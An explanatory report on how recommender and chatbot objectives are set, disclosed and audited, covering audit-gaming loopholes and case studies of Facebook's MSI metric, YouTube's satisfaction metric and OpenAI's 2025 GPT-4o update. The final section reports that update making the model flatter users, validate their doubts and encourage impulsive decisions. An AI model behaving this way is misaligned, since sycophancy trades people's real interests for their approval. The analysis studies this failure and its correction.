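Article 27 also requires platforms to publish the main parameters of their recommenders. When the Knight-Georgetown Institute examined these disclosures in 2025, it found long lists of the signals platforms use but little about how much each one counts. Only TikTok and Snap gave any information on this, and both said engagement counts most. No platform disclosed the metrics it uses to judge either its recommenders or the teams that build them. By March 2025, the European Commission had opened several inquiries into recommender systems but had not resolved any of them.

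In the United States, courts have blocked some disclosure laws because they probably violated companies' freedom of speech. The institute therefore kept its American proposals relatively narrow. It also describes a Minnesota law that requires platforms to disclose every product experiment on more than 1,000 users and any negative effects. For a wellbeing check, this would be more useful than a list of signals, because outsiders could see which harmful results a company had found.

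### Internal review, outside audit and public disclosure

A company's own reviewers can see all the data and act within days, but they work for an organisation that may lose money if they find a fault. Facebook's resistance to fixes is an example of this conflict of interest. An outside auditor has less of a conflict but depends on what the company makes available. Public disclosure lets anyone compare platforms, though most readers can't verify what the platforms disclose.

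The Knight-Georgetown Institute's proposals combine all three approaches. Platforms would publish their data sources, the weights in their ranking formulas, their measures of long-term value to users, and the metrics they use to evaluate product teams. The team metrics matter for the problem of pace because if a team's bonuses depend only on quarterly engagement, its managers have little reason to wait for wellbeing results, whatever the company's stated objective.

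The institute also explains how a platform could game these disclosures, and proposes countermeasures:

- **Weights.** Suppose a formula gives 6 points for each predicted minute of viewing. If the platform measures time in seconds, the weight becomes 0.1 and looks negligible, although the ranking stays the same. The remedy is to multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its signal. If that is 5 minutes, or 300 seconds, both versions give 30.
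- **Team metrics.** A platform could publish one set of metrics and judge its staff by another, so an independent auditor needs access to the real set.
- **Holdouts.** A platform could stop maintaining the models that serve the holdout group, whose experience would then get worse and make the current system look like an improvement. The auditor therefore has to inspect both systems, and also check who is in the holdout.

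Some checks don't need the platform's cooperation. Regulators in the United Kingdom and Australia already survey people regularly about their experiences online, and the institute suggests using these surveys to check what platforms report about themselves.

The institute's year-long holdout, which would still receive urgent safety fixes, can show whether the year's other changes made people better or worse off, but not whether the objective was right to begin with. If optimizing for minutes watched was already making viewers lose sleep, both groups will sleep equally badly, and comparing them won't reveal the harm. To test the objective, an auditor needs a group whose recommender has a different objective.

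Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call on companies that provide large language models to offer at least one widely accessible mode that they optimise and evaluate for users' long-term wellbeing. Users would opt into this mode and could choose the assistant's role: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks along with them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would briefly justify any disagreement, and users could overrule it. Anderson and colleagues argue that such guidance is more likely to succeed if its objectives are stated openly.

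Review would also be easier if providers openly stated their systems' objectives. If a provider says that its coach mode aims to help users make progress towards their goals and have less regret, users and researchers can ask people about both a few months later. They would have nothing definite to test if the provider described the mode only as "supportive".

The weakness is that users have to opt in, which few did when Instagram let them hide like counts. The Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes making long-term value the default for everyone where the law allows. A default would reach far more people, but it would also give the company more power to decide what is good for them, so outside review of the objective would matter more.

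### Passing an audit without reducing harm

Publishing an audit metric in advance gives a platform a new target, and Goodhart's law applies to that target too. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) shows how a platform could pass an audit while exposing people to as much harm as before.

In the model, a classifier gives every version of every item a harm score between 0 and 1. The audit score is the average over everything the platform shows, and the platform passes if the average stays within a limit. But the same item can appear with different captions, thumbnails or summaries, and the platform chooses which version to show. In an invented example, a video promoting a crash diet scores 0.85 under its original caption and 0.10 under "My healthy week". If the platform switches to the second caption, its audit score improves even though viewers watch the same video.

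Burnat and Davidson built an artificial catalogue of four harmless and three harmful items. Each harmful item had an original version and a disguised version that the classifier scored much lower. They then calculated which mix would benefit the platform most while still passing the audit.

In the proposed defence, the *semantic envelope*, the auditor groups all versions with the same meaning and gives each the highest score in its group, so switching captions no longer helps.

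| Audit limit | Harmful share, each version scored separately | Harmful share, semantic envelope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 1.2% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 7.4% |

Without the defence, the platform passed the strictest of these audits while everything it showed was harmful. With the defence, the auditor also gets a guarantee:

harmful share ≤ audit score / α

Here α is the lowest score that any harmful group receives, which was 0.85 in this catalogue. A platform that passes with a score of 0.20 can therefore show at most 0.20 / 0.85, or about 24%, harmful material, whatever mix it chooses. Burnat and Davidson also prove that the envelope raises scores as little as possible while giving all versions in a group the same score and never scoring one below the classifier's own figure. Using each group's average score instead would let the harmful share rise to 14.6% at the 0.20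 limit.

The platform has a reason to resist, because its own benefit at that limit falls from 0.82 to 0.67 under the envelope.

All of this evidence comes from artificial data. In 500 random catalogues, the average harmful share was 100% without the envelope and 11.6% with it, but Burnat and Davidson designed the catalogues so that disguises would fool the classifier. The results show that the loophole can be large and that an auditor can close it. They don't show how often real platforms use it.

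The guarantee also depends on the quality of the classifier and the grouping. If the classifier gives every version of some harmful item a score of 0.05 or less, the bound at the 0.20 limit becomes at least 0.20 / 0.05 = 4, which is useless for a share that can't exceed 1. Burnat and Davidson recommend reporting such items separately as uncertified. If the auditor wrongly labels a single harmful version as harmless, the platform can show that version to everyone. The auditor therefore has to check each version or establish an error rate that holds for every version, rather than rely on a high average rate of agreement among labelers.

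The defence doesn't cover a platform that invents new kinds of disguise or lobbies over the grouping rules. It also assumes that a new caption doesn't change the harm. But a prominent warning might protect some viewers, and if the auditor groups the versions with and without it together, the platform gets no credit for adding it.

Even an audit that no platform could game would cover only the harms it measures. The video service could pass by removing every crash-diet video and still keep viewers up until two in the morning with dramas whose content is harmless.

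## Three deployed objectives under review: Facebook, YouTube and ChatGPT

Facebook, YouTube and OpenAI have each revised an objective after deciding it was serving people badly. Facebook's case has by far the most public evidence, because a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed a large set of internal documents in 2021. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, Wall Street Journal) describes some of them, and *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz, CNN) describes others. The evidence on YouTube and ChatGPT comes mostly from the companies.

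### Why Facebook changed its objective

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced a change to the News Feed, the ranked list of posts where people spend most of their time on the platform. He wanted Facebook to be "good for people's well-being", according to Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg says Facebook is changing its news feed*. He changed the product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to encouraging more "meaningful social interactions", which the company shortened to MSI.

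In *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, Stray (2020) reconstructs Facebook's reasoning from public statements. Research had linked passive scrolling to envy and lower wellbeing, and active exchanges with friends to a feeling of connection. Facebook therefore used interaction as a proxy for wellbeing. Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

Facebook also had a commercial reason, which it publicised less. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. According to a 2020 memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote, the teams that studied the decline "never really figured out why" it happened, though they suspected that video and other professional content were partly responsible.

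One change could serve both aims because, as an employee said in an internal training video, people will probably leave an app that is bad for them. But interactions can also rise while wellbeing falls, and then the company has to decide which aim comes first.

### How the points worked

Facebook built the first version of the metric in just over a month. It gave each kind of interaction a number of points:

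| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 according to Metz, 30 according to Hagey and Horwitz |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. The ranking algorithm predicted which posts would lead to interactions and moved those posts up the feed.

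The weights came from two main sources, according to the internal note that Metz describes. Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. Facebook also ran experiments in which some posts received a few more likes or comments than usual. It used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write.

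Those experiments measured what keeps people posting, which is the commercial aim. A comment can get someone to post again without improving her life, for instance if she has to post to defend herself.

The formula also could not distinguish friendly comments from hostile ones. If each word counts as a token, "You should be ashamed of yourself" earns 30 points, while "Congratulations to you both" is one word too short to count as significant. If interactions between friends receive full weight, a stranger's insult earns 9 points (30 × 0.3) and a friend's like earns 1. The research Facebook cited was about interacting with people you care about, so it gave little support for rewarding insults from strangers.

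### What happened after the launch

The change worked by Facebook's business measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz cites an internal note recording an increase in time spent on the News Feed. Both could be true if people spent less time on other parts of Facebook.

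Some effects on users were also good. According to one memo, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many thought the quality of their feeds had gone down.

In the autumn, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain. A BuzzFeed post about things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all those comments were long enough to count as significant, they were worth as much as 480,000 likes before any reduction for distance. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals had trouble finding an audience. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

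He stood to gain from reversing the change, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, but Facebook's own analysis gave him some support. A memo from that November reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts had more negative comments, and that the pattern held across 13 other popular publishers and domains. The comments may not have caused the clicks, because a shocking story can attract both. Either way, a publisher that wanted traffic had a reason to provoke people, and the memo's author warned that some would do so at the expense of their audience's wellbeing.

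Political parties described the same incentive. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. Politicians have a motive to blame an algorithm for their own negative campaigning, but parties in several countries gave similar accounts, including some that had benefited from going negative.

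Facebook told CNN that before launch it had run three tests of the new metric, at various strengths, on a subset of users. Such tests can show how those users respond to existing posts, but not how publishers and political parties will adapt, since they have little reason to change what they write until the new ranking reaches most of their audience.

Other researchers in the company found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares. One part of the algorithm, *downstream MSI*, made this worse. It raised a post in someone's feed if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. Suppose Ana's cousin shares a false story about a vaccine. Even if Ana would ignore it, the story could appear near the top of her feed because strangers would be likely to argue about it if she passed it on.

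### Which fixes Facebook adopted

Facebook quickly revised the objective after finding that it reduced usage. In April 2018, three months after the launch, the company found that MSI was lowering the number of daily Facebook users on Android phones in India. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it would combine MSI with more recommended video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased visits.

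Fixes for outrage and misinformation took longer. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting the spread of "deep reshares", where the viewer is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. Early tests showed that reducing downstream MSI for civic and health information limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending it to other topics. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but said Facebook wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

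That condition made it hard to correct the metric. Hostile comments earn points, so a change that prevents them will lower MSI even if everyone is better off. A company that rejects any change that materially lowers MSI will tend to reject the repairs that work best. Facebook needed a measure outside the objective, such as the feed-quality surveys from 2018, to judge whether losing those points was good or bad for users.

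Facebook also changed the point values. In December 2019 all reaction emojis still had the same weight. The company later cut "angry" to 1.5 points and planned to cut it to zero around October 2020, when it would also stop counting deleted and single-character comments. According to a July 2020 proposal, staff had discussed with the communications team whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable". Reducing the emoji's weight did not address angry comments, which at launch had been worth six times as much as a reaction.

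In August 2021 Facebook announced wider tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that for sensitive topics such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

### Diagnosing Facebook's objective

The main fault was a misspecified objective. Facebook's system did produce more interactions, so a stronger optimiser would probably have found more posts like BuzzFeed's. Those posts scored well from the start because the formula counted an argument as a meaningful interaction. Backstrom comes close to conceding this for political content.

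The objective also became a worse guide over time, as publishers and political parties learnt what it rewarded. This is an example of Goodhart's law and doesn't mean that people's needs had changed. Some of the mismatch that looks like the result of change was there from the start. Ethan Zuckerman, a media researcher, told Metz that people in Myanmar used Facebook more as a news service than as a personal network, so a metric built around friends and family had never suited them. Facebook's finding that MSI had stopped increasing visits is better evidence of an outdated objective, but visits are a business measure.

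None of this shows whether the change made people's lives better or worse overall. The gains from seeing more from friends may have been widespread but hard to notice, while the harm was concentrated in politics and news. The two news reports on the leaked documents do not include measurements of users' wellbeing before and after the change.

Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* reports two defences from a Facebook spokesperson. The first was that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, since some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a fair reply to the charge that Facebook caused polarisation in general, but the internal researchers had made a narrower claim about what the ranking rewarded. The spokesperson also cited research that meaningful engagement with friends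 and family on Facebook is better for wellbeing than the alternative. This supports the intended goal but doesn't show whether the points measured that kind of engagement.

The leaked documents have limits as evidence. CNN and other outlets worked from redacted copies, and the report on political parties doesn't name the parties. Many of the memos came from staff whose job was to find problems with the platform, so the memos may cover harms more than benefits. The documents are more reliable on what Facebook's researchers believed and which fixes they proposed than on how much harm the algorithm caused.

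Data from outside the company doesn't show the cause either. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) cites figures from the tracking company NewsWhip: engagement with stories was 50% higher in early 2019 than in 2018, and "angry" was the most common reaction to political content. The article notes that such content might have risen even if the algorithm hadn't promoted it.

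A later study compared posts by local Republican and Democratic parties on Facebook and Twitter from 2016 to 2021. According to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, engagement with Republican pages rose on Facebook by autumn 2018 but not on Twitter. The researchers thought changes in Facebook's ranking might have doubled total shares of Republican posts relative to Democratic ones in the first half of 2019, even though the Democrats posted more often. Both platforms were exposed to the same elections, so national politics alone is less likely to explain the rise. Other changes on Facebook could also have contributed, and the rise came several months after the announcement. Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, said they couldn't identify the cause without the algorithm.

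Meta, Facebook's parent company, called the finding implausible because MSI had reduced the amount of public content, including posts from political parties. Both claims could be true, since a change could reduce political posts overall and still favour the most provocative ones that remain. In any case, shares measure which party gained attention and are weak evidence about wellbeing.

### YouTube's move from watch time to satisfaction

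At first, YouTube recommended videos that people were likely to click on. The company found in 2011 that many of these clicks led to misleading videos, such as a fan talking in his bedroom when the viewer wanted tennis highlights. In 2012 it added watch time to the objective, and it reports that views immediately fell by 20%.

Cristos Goodrow, who became a vice president of engineering at YouTube, campaigned inside the company for watch time as the objective. In an account that Stray quotes, Goodrow reasoned that viewers are "by definition" happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video. If longer viewing counts as happiness by definition, no evidence about viewers can show that the objective is wrong.

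YouTube optimised hard for watch time, with a goal of one billion hours a day. In 2016 its engineers found about 150 improvements, some of which raised watch time by as little as 0.2%. Even if each had added only 0.2%, together they would have raised it by about 35%. Recommendations accounted for 40% of watch time in early 2014 and 70% in 2017, according to Arab News.

The warning signs YouTube has described publicly are mostly personal impressions. Jim McFadden, an engineer on the recommendation system, worried that too many people felt their evenings of sports highlights and makeup tutorials were a waste. Goodrow wrote that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. Google later said that watching for longer doesn't mean someone is having a positive experience.

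YouTube responded by surveying viewers, asking them to rate a video they watched from one to five stars. Only time spent on videos with four or five stars counts as *valued watchtime*. Suppose a viewer spends three hours on clips she rates at three stars and half an hour on a lecture she rates at five. Her watch time is three and a half hours, but her valued watchtime is half an hour. Like other platforms, YouTube uses a model to predict the missing ratings. It checks the predictions against some real ratings that it kept out of the model's training.

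Satisfied viewers can still be misinformed. In 2017 Goodrow acknowledged that people report satisfaction with "quite a variety of things", including videos that claim the moon landings were a hoax. Bergen and Shaw (2019) report in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* that loyal fans tend to rate a channel highly whatever it shows. One channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes on its latest videos.

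YouTube therefore lets responsibility override satisfaction. Human evaluators judge whether videos are misleading, intolerant or harmful, and a model trained on their judgements demotes similar videos. In the United States, this reduced the watch time that such "borderline" videos got from recommendations outside viewers' subscriptions by 70%. Tubefilter (2021) quotes Goodrow as ranking satisfaction second, after responsibility.

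Watch time was misspecified, because people could watch for hours and regret it. Satisfaction, the later objective, looks more like one that went out of date. YouTube says that clicks, watch time and surveys worked well for music and entertainment, but over the years more people came to the site for news and information, where a satisfying video may be false. Some viewers must have believed false videos from the beginning, so the growing demand for news may only have made an old flaw more serious. YouTube hasn't published evidence that would show whether the objective went out of date or was flawed from the start.

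The timing of the revision is unclear. Stray dates the first satisfaction metrics to 2015, a YouTube spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw that the algorithm changed in 2016, and Arab News reported that a new satisfaction feature arrived in January 2017. These may have been stages of one gradual change. In 2017 Arab News still described viewing time as YouTube's chief goal. In 2019, people familiar with the company's plans told Bergen and Shaw that it was tracking "quality watch time" but had not settled how the metric worked. Yet YouTube uses such metrics to guide staff pay as well as its software.

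It is also unclear how much weight YouTube gives to satisfaction. Mozilla argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of wellbeing, citing a 2019 paper by Google engineers. According to Stray, that paper describes a recommender with both engagement objectives, such as clicks, and satisfaction objectives, such as likes. So engagement was still part of the system, but a list of objectives doesn't show which takes priority when they conflict. In 2025 Search Engine Journal quoted a YouTube representative who said the company tries to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do. This is evidence that YouTube still surveys viewers, but it doesn't show that the surveys have made them better off.

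### Whether the companies asked the people affected

Stray's main criticism of both platforms is that there is no record of them consulting the people who were supposed to benefit, and no public evaluation of the results. In Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, Stray explains that Facebook did survey users to get data for its model, but users had no part in choosing the metric.

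The documents that became public a year later fit this distinction. Facebook surveyed 69,000 people and their answers influenced the weights, so the company had consulted users more than Stray could have known. But Facebook asked them which kinds of feedback they valued. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the survey seemed not to have covered the content of posts or comments. A person could say she valued comments over likes, but not that she would prefer fewer arguments. As far as the documents show, people outside Facebook who live with its effects on politics had no say.

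Outsiders also had an incomplete idea of the metric they would have been consulted about. In early 2018 Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook would measure the interactions people "report to us as meaningful". Stray reasonably took this to mean that the metric came from user surveys. The leaked documents describe a formula that counted behaviour and used surveys to help set the weights. If Facebook had published the points in 2018, others could have noticed that an insult could earn as many points as a kind word.

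Stray also objects that both companies optimised for individuals, when the wellbeing of a community is more than the sum of its members' satisfaction. For example, each of the Polish party's supporters may have enjoyed an attack on the other side, but the whole country still had to live with nastier politics.

Stray admits that nobody knows how to ask a billion users which metric they would choose, but publishing results is much easier. Facebook told investors that related changes to its video product had cut time on the platform by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day. It could also have reported whether people found more of their interactions meaningful.

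### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

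OpenAI's intended goal for ChatGPT was reasonably clear. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wanted it to help users "explore ideas, make decisions, or envision possibilities". OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

The objective combined reward signals that rated the model's answers during training on criteria such as whether they were correct, safe and helpful, and whether users liked them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

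This can happen even if no signal becomes less accurate. In a hypothetical example, a user asks about quitting his job to sell an unpromising invention.

| Answer | Primary signal | Predicted user rating | Score at weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Score at weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out a serious flaw | 8 | 4 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Praises his courage | 6 | 9 | 6.3 | 7.2 |

The honest answer scores higher with the first pair of weights, and the flattering answer scores higher with the second. OpenAI doesn't give the real weights in its accounts.

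Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which gave the new model to a small random group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy. It launched the model because of the users' response, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

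The A/B tests were a weak check on this objective in particular. They measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. The update had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, so a good result on that measure showed mainly that the training had worked. Facebook made the same mistake when it judged repairs to MSI by their effect on MSI. The testers' impressions were vaguer than the A/B results but more independent of the ratings used in training.

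OpenAI corrected its mistake much faster. It completed the release on Friday 25 April and saw by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could act this quickly partly because the previous version still existed, whereas Facebook couldn't restore the way parties had campaigned before 2018. It also helped that anyone can recognise flattery by reading a few answers.

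The company also changed its review process. It promised to treat problems like deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence of a problem is only qualitative. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an early trial for volunteers, and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. This should make it easier for testers to stop a bad update, but the published account doesn't specify how many of them have to object, or how strongly.

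### How far the evidence supports a diagnosis for ChatGPT

Misspecification is the most likely fault, because the new signal rewarded answers people liked, and people sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. But OpenAI presented this as an early assessment. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including changes to how the model uses its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

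Two tests would help to show whether the flattery came from the objective or from the optimisation. OpenAI could retrain the model without the user ratings and see whether the flattery disappeared. It could also use the combined reward to score pairs of honest and flattering answers. If the flattering answers scored higher, the objective was wrong, whereas higher scores for the honest ones would mean that the model had failed to learn a sound objective, which is an optimisation error in the broad sense. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts reports such a test.

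OpenAI's idea of what it needed to check was also out of date. The company wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Flattery that does little damage when someone shares a poem is dangerous when someone asks whether to stop taking medication. The old objective may have been adequate for earlier uses, but a review that started from current uses might have found the gap before the update exposed it.

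OpenAI had some warning. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* describes two studies by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a month before the update. Most people had a neutral relationship with ChatGPT, but heavy use was correlated with loneliness, emotional dependence and less social contact. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them. The correlation was still a good reason to check personal conversations separately. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of its launch process.

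OpenAI first responded by promising to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. That would reduce the reward for an answer that pleases a user today and embarrasses them next week, but it wouldn't help a user who grows more dependent on ChatGPT while staying satisfied with it.

*What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states OpenAI's broader aim, which is less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Whether people finish their task is closer to what they need than how long they spend. Return visits have the same weakness as any retention measure, because they also count users who come back out of dependence.

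OpenAI also had 170 physicians and psychologists review more than 1,800 of its models' responses to mental health situations, Platformer reported later in 2025. A newer model gave 39 to 52% fewer bad responses than GPT-4o. The clinicians disagreed up to 29% of the time about whether a response was desirable, so even expert judgment doesn't always provide a single correct answer to train a model on.

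The review is a better check than thumbs-up ratings because the judges weren't the people the model was trained to please. But it assessed individual responses and didn't track how users fared afterwards. Both the review and the statement of aims date from 2025, and neither shows how OpenAI weighs wellbeing in its training in 2026 or whether anyone outside the company can check.
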